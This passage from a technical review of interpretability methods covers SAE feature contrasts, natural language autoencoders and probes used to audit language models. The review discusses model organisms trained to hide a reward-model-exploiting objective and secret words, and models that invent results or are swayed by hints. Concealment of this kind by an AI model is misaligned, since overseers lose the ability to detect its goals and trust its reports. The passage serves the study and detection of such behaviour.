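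A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so with thousands of replies, a difference too small to be useful can have a tiny p-value. A common measure of size alone is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the strengths. In an unpaired test with $n$ replies in each condition, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so four times as much data doubles $t$ for the same $d$.

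### A feature for the word "keys"

A large effect can also mislead if the two conditions differ in wording. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model completed 239 of 300 sentences correctly. Of the SAE's 24,576 features, 146 differed between failures and successes after Holm's correction. The top feature, whose automated label described cryptographic keys, had a mean strength of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a $d$ of 2.93.

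In 45 of the sentences, the object that changed hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those and on only 19 of the other 255, so the feature was responding to a word that happened to accompany failure. Removing the feature's contribution from the activations did not help, as the model then got two of the 45 sentences right instead of three. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also regenerated the sentences with different random seeds. Across five seeds, the model failed on 75 to 93 per cent of the "keys" sentences, but this feature ranked first only once.

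### A model organism that hides its objective

Concealment is harder to study this way, because researchers rarely know what a model is concealing. They do know what the Claude Haiku 3.5 organism mentioned earlier conceals, which is that it exploits supposed biases in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B, together with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers have also used this organism to test auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model.

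The replication has three training stages. In the first, the model learns from synthetic documents that describe 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even when it doesn't suit the dish. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other, in this case the one that exploits more of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues held five biases out of this stage, but the model came to exploit those too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

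The third stage trains the model to hide the objective. Claude wrote conversations designed to extract a confession, and DPO then trained the model to prefer replies that hid the objective over replies that revealed it. Before this stage, automated questioning often got the model to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the questioner knew the objective.

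Sheshadri and colleagues also searched briefly for relevant SAE features, without comparing two conditions. They summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the DPO prompts, and examined the top 20. One, feature 30277, was active where the model applied a bias, such as when it recommended a film or wrote a number with needless decimals. In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. They were unsure whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

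### Forty-three features in concealing replies

An independent researcher looked for features that separate concealment from confession, using the 3,573 pairs from the third stage. Each pair has a concealing and a confessing reply to the same prompt. The researcher ran each final reply through the organism, averaged the layer-50 activations over the reply's tokens, and encoded the average with a public SAE that has 65,536 features and was trained on the ordinary Llama model. Forty-three features remained significant after Bonferroni correction. On a separate set of 57,000 examples about exploiting biases, the features associated with concealment showed no difference.

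The researcher repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B without the organism's training. The table gives the mean strength on concealing replies minus the mean strength on confessing replies.

| Feature | Difference in the organism | p-value in the organism | Difference in ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | $7.29\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0200 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | $5.28\times10^{-30}$ | 0.0015 |
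| 33404 | 0.0168 | $5.41\times10^{-8}$ | about 0 |
| 4028 | 0.0144 | $4.47\times10^{-6}$ | not given |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | $1.37\times10^{-3}$ | 0.0283 |

Feature 57634 separated the replies even better in the ordinary model, so its difference predates the training. Half of the difference for feature 53054 also existed before the training. Most of the difference for feature 6725, and nearly all of the difference for feature 33404, appeared only after the training.

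The write-up has some mistakes. Its table of features that pass the correction includes feature 4028, whose p-value is about six times the cut-off. The text describes paired t-tests, but the published code runs unpaired ones. The study probably missed some findings as a result, because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other and a paired test would have removed the variation they share. The text also describes all 43 features as stronger in concealing replies, although the code counts significant differences in either direction.

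Only 54 features had a p-value below 0.001, fewer than the 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 had been active and the test well calibrated. The unpaired test may explain part of the shortfall. Most features were also probably never active, since averaging before encoding erases those that are strong on only a few tokens.

The differences that passed the correction are small. With 3,573 replies in each condition, the p-value of feature 6725 implies a $t$ of about 11.4 and a $d$ of about 0.27. Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported the same $t$ for the "keys" feature, where $d$ was 2.93. If the strengths followed normal distributions, a threshold on feature 6725 would classify about 55 per cent of the replies correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. A $d$ of 0.12 would have passed the correction.

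A more serious problem is that the code gives the model only the reply, without the conversation before it, so the activations depend only on the reply's text. A true denial and a false one with the same wording would have produced identical activations, so the study could not have found a signal of concealment independent of wording.

The passages that most activate the top features support the same conclusion. Feature 6725 activates strongly on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and feature 53054 on openings such as "That's an excellent question". An honest reply could contain either phrase. Both phrases are also visible in the model's output, so these features reveal nothing that the output leaves out.

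How the pairs were made makes wording an even more likely explanation. To obtain concealing replies, Sheshadri and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct the model to lie about its behaviour and never mention reward models or studies of AI. They sampled other replies without that prompt, then filtered the results into pairs. The concealing replies therefore avoid terms that confessions use freely. Because the third stage trained the organism on these pairs, even feature 33404 may respond to text the model had learned to prefer, regardless of what that text conceals. Testing the feature on pairs the organism was not trained on would help settle this.

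When the researcher averaged over the full conversation instead of the reply, the effect vanished. Dilution is a simpler explanation than the write-up's conclusion that the signal is local to the reply. If the reply makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference between the two averages shrinks to roughly a tenth, and the unpaired test treats all the variation between conversations as noise. The code also cuts each text off after 512 tokens. If the full-conversation run had the same limit, some long conversations would have lost the reply. When comparing two models' responses in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by running the SAE's model on the prompt and the response but pooling only over the response.

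Averaging over every token can also create spurious differences between texts of different lengths. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined the extremely large activations that many models produce at a few positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the activations, but only 3 per cent once they excluded the first position in each text. A huge vector at one position contributes less to the average of a longer text, so if confessions are longer than denials, features aligned with that vector could differ because of length alone. Delisle and Tan did not test the SAE used in the concealment study, but dropping the first token would be an easy check.

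The study compared features between two sets of replies but did not run an NLA or any other verbaliser on them, so it provides no evidence that a verbal explanation would have missed the difference. Given the stock phrases, an explanation might well have included it.

### Separating a property from its usual words

Changing the words while keeping the property fixed, or the reverse, tests for a wording effect more directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They compared written reasoning with ordinary web text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 features with the largest $d$ in each. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. This alone significantly increased the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features,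 depending on the combination.

Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 of the features that did not respond to the inserted tokens. For each feature, it tried to write passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook solutions. The standard was strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass such a test alone.

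Their theoretical analysis suggests why SAEs might favour verbal cues. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as a direction for the word "wait", plus a component of length about $b$ that varies between pieces of reasoning across $k-1$ perpendicular directions. The typical value along each of those directions is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. As $k$ grows, the varied component disappears from the code while the cue remains. Concealment can also take many forms, so a dictionary might represent "As an AI language model" more readily than concealment itself. Inserting that phrase into confessing replies would test whether it alone can activate feature 6725.

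A contrast can find the right feature when the target is a definite topic. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model and a Qwen model to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. It subtracted the part of each activation that a dictionary from a panel of reference models could reconstruct, then trained a new SAE on the remainder. The planted objective's feature ranked first in all six runs when transcripts that showed the objective were compared with control transcripts. However, the objectives were openly visible in the responses, so someone who read the same transcripts would have noticed them too. The feature's top passages recommended the mousse by name.

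Training can also change features regardless of its content. In one experiment on small open models, fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthened features for villainous or manipulative characters, but fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of them, though by less. Someone who compared the bad-advice model only with the model before fine-tuning would have attributed the whole increase to the bad advice.

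Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, faced similar confounds when they compared successful and failed runs of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, on ten simulated tasks. Failed runs last until a time limit, so late in a run its length alone reveals the outcome. They therefore tested their predictor against one that always guesses the more common outcome at that moment, and their predictor did better in the early and middle parts of a run. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed. These failures came from four different tasks, so the feature did not simply mark one difficult task.

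A feature that separates the two conditions may also depend on how one SAE happened to divide up the activations. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting points, and only 44 to 68 per cent of the features recurred from one to another. A difference that also appears with a second SAE is less likely to have this problem.

### Comparing collections of text

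The same method can describe how two collections of text from any source differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each feature's maximum strength. They then ranked the features by the difference between the two collections in the share of texts on which each was active. A language model relabelled the top 200 and summarised them as at most ten hypotheses. They tested the method on film descriptions of known genres and replies written in known tones. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), and the ratings averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. They also used the method to compare Grok-4 with nine other recent models, and found that Grok-4 was more likely to clarify ambiguous questions.

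Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE method with two methods in which a language model reads pairs of texts and proposes differences. The SAE method's main advantage was that it used fewer tokens. It encodes each response once and can reuse the result, so comparing many models took 3.5 million tokens, against 25.3 and 27.5 million for the other methods. Comparing two models took 0.7 million, against 1.3 and 1.7 million. The SAE's hypotheses also described larger differences on average.

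Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found no such advantage in quality. They generated hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts and tested them on 500 others. Frequency was the share of prompts to which a hypothesis applied, and accuracy was how often it then identified the right model. The two methods scored about the same on both measures. The earlier comparison had used a score equivalent to

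$$\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

which gives 0.1 both to a hypothesis that applies to a tenth of prompts and is always right, and to one that always applies but is right only 55 per cent of the time.

The SAE's hypotheses were also closer to the level of individual tokens. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, whereas the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that the average response fell from 496 tokens to 68.

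Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume its user was female. Neither method detected this hidden trait, because it hardly ever affected the model's responses to these prompts. In such comparisons, the SAE belongs to a separate model that processes the finished text, so it cannot reveal a signal that exists only inside the model that wrote the text. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's own activations might have revealed the assumption.

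### Known and unknown differences

When the analyst already knows which distinction to look for, SAE features seldom beat the raw activations. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on features did no better than classifiers trained on activations. They attribute this to the information an SAE loses in reconstruction. Later studies found similar results using AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For GPT-2 small's failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi obtained 0.927 from the top 100 features and 0.929 from the activations. For robot failures, Rogers and colleagues obtained 0.81 from features and 0.80 from activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that features from Gemma-2-27B were equal to or slightly worse than activations at detecting deception on most datasets. A linear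 probe is therefore the better first choice for an auditor who has labelled examples of the concealment they want to detect.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding differences nobody has specified in advance. An analyst has to choose a property to test for with a probe, but can rank thousands of candidates from an SAE. When Jiang and colleagues searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, they found that features for mathematics in the prompts tended to appear alongside a feature for hope in the responses. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3 had learned to add to its answers. A language model that read the same data had not found the link.

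This defence of SAEs has limits. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a rival view that the most important problems involve known concepts, and the results of Kempf and colleagues show that a language model can discover unexpected differences too if they are visible in the text. The argument for SAEs is strongest when a difference exists only in the activations, but such differences are the hardest to confirm. Peng and colleagues point out that once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and no longer need the SAE, but this does not work for a signal that the output omits. To confirm such a signal, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model was doing, for example from a secret they trained into it or a second run without the hint.

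## Tests of verbal explanations where the answer is known

Researchers can show that an explanation omits something only if they have independent evidence of what the activation held. One way to get this evidence is to rerun the model with one thing changed, as Denamganaï did in the hint test.

### A hint that changed the answer

Qwen2.5-7B answered four-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The model saw each question once without a hint and once with each of four hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata that included the answer, the code of a hidden grading function, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the model chose that option 15 to 35 percentage points more often than without the hint.

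Denamganaï then compared two kinds of prompt. On one question whose correct answer was A, the model answered B without a hint. It switched to D when the professor favoured D, so that hint caused the answer. It still answered B when the professor favoured B, so that hint didn't change the answer. In both transcripts, the model gives the letter named in the hint, so the two cases can be distinguished only by comparing them with the run without a hint.

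The activations came from the point just before the model wrote its answer letter. For Qwen, a linear probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 0.72 on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.76. Yet none of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. A judge model was no better at identifying which of Qwen's answers the hints had caused when it read the matching explanations than when it read explanations from other prompts.

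The probe might have detected only whether the hint was wrong, rather than whether it changed the answer. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas hints that matched the model's own answer usually pointed to the right one. Predicting that every wrong hint changed the answer would score 0.82 on the MMLU prompts. This shortcut fails on questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, because every hint in that subset pointed to a wrong option. The probe still scored 0.84 on the MMLU questions in that subset, although the sample was small and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96.

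Denamganaï also favoured the probe by comparing nine positions and keeping the one where it did best on Qwen. This cannot explain the stronger results on Gemma, because the position was already fixed before that test. But the explanations came only from that position, and they did not even reveal which of the four hints the prompt contained. Explanations of the hint's own tokens might well have mentioned the hint, although the model had not yet chosen an answer when it processed those tokens.

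### A true account among close rivals

Facts about the conversation should be easier to convey than facts about what caused an answer. Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations convey such facts, using 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model read each transcript and wrote short, true accounts of its topic, the kind of exchange, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then altered one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. One edit changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. A judge model read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that the explanation supported.

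The rivals may have features in common that give away the true account without any evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï also gave the judge explanations from the wrong conversations. Let $A$ be the share of rivals that the true account outranks, with ties counting as half, and let $A_0$ be the same share with the wrong explanation. The gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is 0 if the explanation adds nothing and 1 if it makes the judge perfect. With Qwen's explanations, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. With Gemma's, the gain was about 25 per cent. When the judge read the transcript instead, the gain was almost 100 per cent, or 92 per cent when a paraphrase replaced the true account. The transcript's score is partly built in, because Denamganaï had discarded any rival that a model reading the transcript preferred to the true account.

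The judge did much better when it used the same explanations to identify the conversation. With Qwen's explanations, it scored 0.857, against 0.5 for guessing, when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The explanations therefore conveyed the gist of a conversation but few of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar alternative, as Denamganaï had predicted.

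The relabelling argument allows for a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, but such a code does not explain this failure. Denamganaï used reconstructors as judges by comparing the vector each one built from the explanation with the vectors it built from the accounts. Gemma's reconstructor had never been trained with Qwen's verbaliser, but it gained 18 per cent from Qwen's explanations, as much as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero when the true account was a paraphrase. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, again only with the original wording, so Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor may share some private conventions.

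Other ways of turning an activation into text did no better. The judge gained 19 per cent from an activation oracle's responses to the request "Describe this text." and at most 7 per cent from logit-lens tokens. The oracle was tested with only this generic request, at a layer it was not trained on, so the result may underestimate how much an oracle could help if asked directly about the rival claims.

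This test does not show where the details were lost. A linear probe that predicted a numerical summary of the transcript from Qwen's activation gained only 17 per cent, and 5 per cent with paraphrased accounts. A single activation may lack the details, or a general-purpose probe may be too crude to recover them.

### Influence without its effect

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood fitted probes for one specific question, which gave a clearer standard for comparison. Two natural language autoencoders (NLAs), one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, explained activations at the last token of the prompt. Sood tested whether the explanations showed which way the prompt had pushed the model, what the model answered, and whether the push had changed its answer.

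The questions were matters of opinion, so changing an answer could not correct a mistake. Some prompts began with a person's short biography and preferred option. Others included a survey in which most people had supposedly chosen one option, or four other questions whose answers were all the same letter. Sood counted the model as swayed if it switched from its original answer to the suggested one.

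A simple classifier then used the words in the explanations to predict each fact. On 200 survey questions, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for the model's answer, and 0.81 and 0.92 for the direction of the influence in the two cases where Sood could measure it. It was only 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the influence had changed the answer. In the biography and survey tests, a classifier that knew only the model's answer did just as well.

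How much more a probe could recover depended on the influence. With the supposed survey, a probe on the same activations scored 0.859, and even a probe limited to one dimension scored 0.765. With the biography, the probe scored 0.683, not far above the 0.616 from the answer alone. The survey test is therefore much stronger evidence of omission than the biography test.

The explanations did better on another dataset, whose 10,000 prompts contained only 32 distinct claims. They predicted whether the model had been swayed with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92, less than 0.1 below the probe's. Sood thinks this dataset was simply easier, because its prompts shared much of their wording and the model was swayed in 47 per cent of them, compared with 6 to 23 per cent of the survey questions. No claim appeared in both the training and test data, but the classifier could still have learned wording that different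 claims shared.

Sood also tested whether stating the effect would improve reconstruction. To 200 explanations from each NLA, Sood added a sentence about whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones, and both led to worse reconstruction than unrelated sentences did. Sood concludes that training probably never rewarded verbalisers for reporting the effect. However, the reconstructor was trained on explanations that rarely contained such sentences, so it may not have been able to use them. Sood proposes retraining an NLA with an added reward for reporting the effect, which would be a stronger test.

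These results rely on word-based classifiers because Sood's judge model failed a test. The judge read pairs of explanations and had to choose the one from a run in which the model had been swayed. It did well when one explanation included a sentence that named the influence. Sood then planted a distinctive word in every explanation from a swayed run and in none of the others. Always choosing the explanation with that word would have given a perfect score, but the judge scored 43.0 per cent on Qwen's explanations and 70.5 per cent on Gemma's.

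Even if the judge detected the word, it also needed information about which group the word marked, and Sood does not mention providing this. The test may therefore overstate how much the judge missed. Even so, a judge's failure to find a signal is weak evidence that the text contains none. Denamganaï's judges did pass a planted-signal check, so their low scores are easier to attribute to the explanations.

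Bazzani and Mossing studied a similar causal question in Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. They compared 438 errors that the square had caused with 438 errors that the model also made without it, on equally difficult questions. Explanations of the activation at the last square stopped improving after the first 100 training steps.

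Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may not record what caused an answer. In support, they cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* by Adam Karvonen and others. It found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Denamganaï's probe shows that some information of this kind can be present just before the answer. The last square comes earlier, and the activation there cannot reflect any options listed after it. Transcripts can also be a weak standard for such predictions. On hint-test prompts where every hint pointed to a wrong option, a judge that read the transcript gained only about 17 per cent for Qwen and 4 per cent for Gemma.

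### What explanations can reveal

In other tests, explanations contained information that the model could not state itself. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, prose from 1700 to 1920, and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed documents that gave away the answer, then asked the model for the blogger's age group, the period of the prose or the essayist's native language. The model answered once from the text and once from NLA explanations of its activations on that text. It was more accurate with the explanations under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

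The comparison somewhat favours the explanations, because the model received eight samples for each of four to eight positions in every document. But the verbaliser worked only from the activations, so these must have contained clues that Qwen did not use when prompted directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text than Qwen was, so a stronger model could find such clues there.

Another test resembles the deleted-spreadsheet example, except that the explanations did contain the signal. Bazzani and Mossing devised 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented a result and did not admit it. Some explanations of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly reported an invention in about 1 per cent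 of transcripts that had none. Results varied too much between training runs for the test to rank different NLAs.

Whether it helped to average activations over more positions depended on the signal. Explanations at any position within an invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, so averaging over more of the passage made it easier to detect, until the window extended beyond the passage. For models with a secret word, averaging made the word harder to detect, because explanations mentioned it mostly at the start of the assistant's turn and other positions diluted the signal.

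### Secret words and text inversion

Text inversion, the weakness described earlier for activation oracles, could also explain these successes. A verbaliser that relied on it would reveal nothing about the model's processing beyond what the transcript shows. This is hard to rule out when the task is to identify a writer's native language, because the essay itself contains clues to the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests with known answers, so they use those tests only to compare NLAs. Denamganaï describes a benchmark with the same problem. NLAs often named an unstated intermediate step, but anyone who read the prompt could also work it out. For example, when a model had to complete a sentence with the symbol for element 26, the intermediate step was "iron".

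Training a model to hint at a secret word gives a known answer against which to check verbal explanations. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models. None of the prompts contained the secret words, and all three copies of a given model received the same chat template and user message.

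At those shared positions, explanations included the copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The text was the same for every copy, so reconstructing it could not produce this difference. The verbaliser must have used information that fine-tuning had added to the activations.

This answers the objection for secret words, but those may be unusually easy to recover because each is a single common word that training makes relevant throughout the conversation. In Liars' Bench, a collection of lying and honest transcripts, a judge found that only about 1 to 2 per cent of explanations concerned the deception. The rate is low partly because it covers every token, including those in prompts and honest replies.

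The choice of which token positions to explain had a large effect. In prompts where an attacker had inserted an instruction into the user's data, explanations of the inserted tokens were 13 to 66 times as likely to concern the attack as explanations of other tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that the structure of the chat, such as where the assistant's turn begins, was usually a better guide to useful positions than measurements of the model's computation. Explaining only the best 5 per cent of positions by this criterion retained at least 95.8 per cent of the success rate from explaining them all on three of four datasets, and 81 per cent on the fourth, Liars' Bench.

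### Explaining the difference between two activations

Since NLA training never compares one activation with another, an analyst might subtract one from the other and have the verbaliser describe the result. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested whether verbalisers could handle such arithmetic. They used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and gave the verbaliser the vector

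$$h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}}$$

They checked whether the explanation contained the target word ("queen" in the example) for 30,176 combinations of this kind. When the activations came from the words' own positions, the target appeared in 80 to 87 per cent of explanations across four open models. One added word appeared in 27 to 34 per cent and the other in 45 to 78 per cent, but the subtracted word almost never appeared. Associations with one added word do not explain the result, because the combination still produced the target 77 to 82 per cent of the time in analogies where the third word's activation alone never did.

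Blasi Núñez and colleagues regard the absence of the subtracted word as correct, because the subtraction is supposed to remove it, so it is not an omission like the missing hint. If the same pattern held for whole replies, an explanation of a denial minus a confession would describe only the denial, and an analyst would need to reverse the subtraction to get a description of the confession.

The study also subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, using the same neutral prompts. Explanations of these differences recovered the secret word for most copies, particularly at positions before the user's message. The word "book" was an exception because explanations often mentioned it whichever word the copy was concealing. The study did not test opposed replies.

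Explanations tended to name the secret word and mention concealment at different positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that one idea may crowd out another in a short text. They then trained the NLAs further with a bonus for naming the word. For Qwen2.5-7B copies not used for training, the rate of naming the secret word rose by an average of 26 percentage points across positions, while the rate of mentioning concealment fell by 9 points. For Gemma-3-12B, both rates rose, so naming the word more often did not always reduce mentions of concealment.

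Broader changes in behaviour were harder to identify. Three copies of Qwen had become misaligned after fine-tuning, one on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on extreme sports. An agent that used NLA explanations to work out what had changed received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The average was 3.18 with activation oracles and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler techniques.

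The agent's low grade with NLAs was partly due to how it read the explanations. They usually began with a description of genre, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Only some explanations mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, and only in passing, so the agent tended to treat the recurring genre descriptions as the main finding.

### An audit in which the features left out the concept

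An auditing experiment on the Claude Haiku 3.5 organism found an omission in the other direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various combinations of tools, including an SAE and an NLA. The SAE and NLA read the same layer, just before the network's midpoint, and had been trained on generic text. To succeed, the agent had to discover the underlying cause of the organism's odd habits, which was its knowledge that reward models supposedly have documented biases.

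In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to display a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read explanations of the response. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for reward-model bias itself. Agents with the NLA could find the cause without access to the organism's training data. Adding the SAE to any combination of tools did not reliably help.

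Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the organism, so their weights already held what it had learned from synthetic documents about the biases. The SAE, however, learned its dictionary from generic text that did not include those documents. In an earlier experiment, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents. The missing feature therefore reflects this SAE's training data and does not show that features in general cannot represent the concept.

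The NLA's starting point also makes its success harder to interpret. The verbaliser might have detected only the chocolate habit in the activation and supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out information already in the organism, which is useful to an auditor whether the connection came from the activation or the verbaliser. The secret-word results of Torrielli and colleagues don't have this ambiguity, because their verbalisers had never trained on the fine-tuned models.

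The NLA's benefit was also limited to certain tasks. It raised the success rate of agents that could search data from later training stages as well as the pretraining data, and those agents mostly searched the later data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where a query about reward models quickly led to the synthetic documents. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

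### Checking explanations against features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLA explanations directly with SAE features, but started from the explanations. They checked whether features supported the claims in each explanation, and generally found strong agreement. The agreement was difficult to measure precisely because the claims were often more specific than the concepts that the features captured.

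An explanation can pass this check while leaving out almost every active feature. In the spreadsheet example, features for workplace chat and missing files could support everything in the NLA's passage, even though it omitted the feature that was active only on the denial. To measure such omissions, researchers would have to start from the features that separate two conditions and count how many the explanations describe.

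No published study appears to have run such a test on an SAE and an NLA with the same opposed inputs. The concealment study included no verbal explanations, and the Haiku 3.5 experiment compared the agents' final reports. The evidence that explanations leave out available information therefore comes mainly from linear probes, which researchers fitted to distinctions they already knew about.

Denamganaï's hint prompts would suit a direct comparison, because the run without a hint supplies the correct answer and the explanations never mention the hint. Researchers could encode the same activations with an SAE and look for a feature that separates the two kinds of prompt on held-out questions. This search might fail even though a probe succeeds, if the signal is spread over many features or lies in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

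## How a language model is used to label features

A search for separating features produces a list of numbered dictionary entries, and someone has to work out what each entry responds to. Dictionaries contain too many features for people to examine them all. In the standard method, a language model labels each feature by reading text where the feature is active. A newer method gives the model the feature's direction instead of example text.

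### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that several later studies adapted. With the optional extras, it has six steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large corpus and record the strength of every feature on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256.
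2. For each feature, sample passages at several strengths. A common choice is to sort the passages where the feature is active into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and draw some from each. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens.
3. Mark the active tokens in each passage with brackets and, optionally, list their strengths.
4. Optionally, add the output tokens that the feature promotes. These are the highest-scoring tokens in $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$, the product of the model's output matrix and the feature's direction. This is the logit lens applied to a feature instead of an activation.
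5. Ask a language model, called the explainer, for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
6. Have a language model, called the scorer, use the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives an example in which the marked tokens are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A good label would be "English idioms".

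The choice of corpus determines which features can be labelled. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active. A feature for false statements by an assistant might rarely be active on web pages, so an analyst who found it in chat transcripts should also sample passages from them.

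When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but did not fit the weaker passages. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest passages alone would not reveal that the feature also responds to other bridges.

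Showing the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes made little difference to EleutherAI's average scores, but it can improve an individual label. One feature in Pythia, a small open model, was active on function words and punctuation marks that had no apparent connection. The tokens it promoted most included "her", "she" and "herself", and from these the explainer identified the feature as one that makes female pronouns more likely.

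### Scoring by simulation and by detection

In simulation scoring, the scorer reads the label and a new passage and predicts the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $s_t$ and the true strengths $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Researchers have usually computed the correlation between a feature's predicted and actual activations mainly on passages where the feature is active, which favours broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer using it could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because few of the test passages would contain the word in another context.

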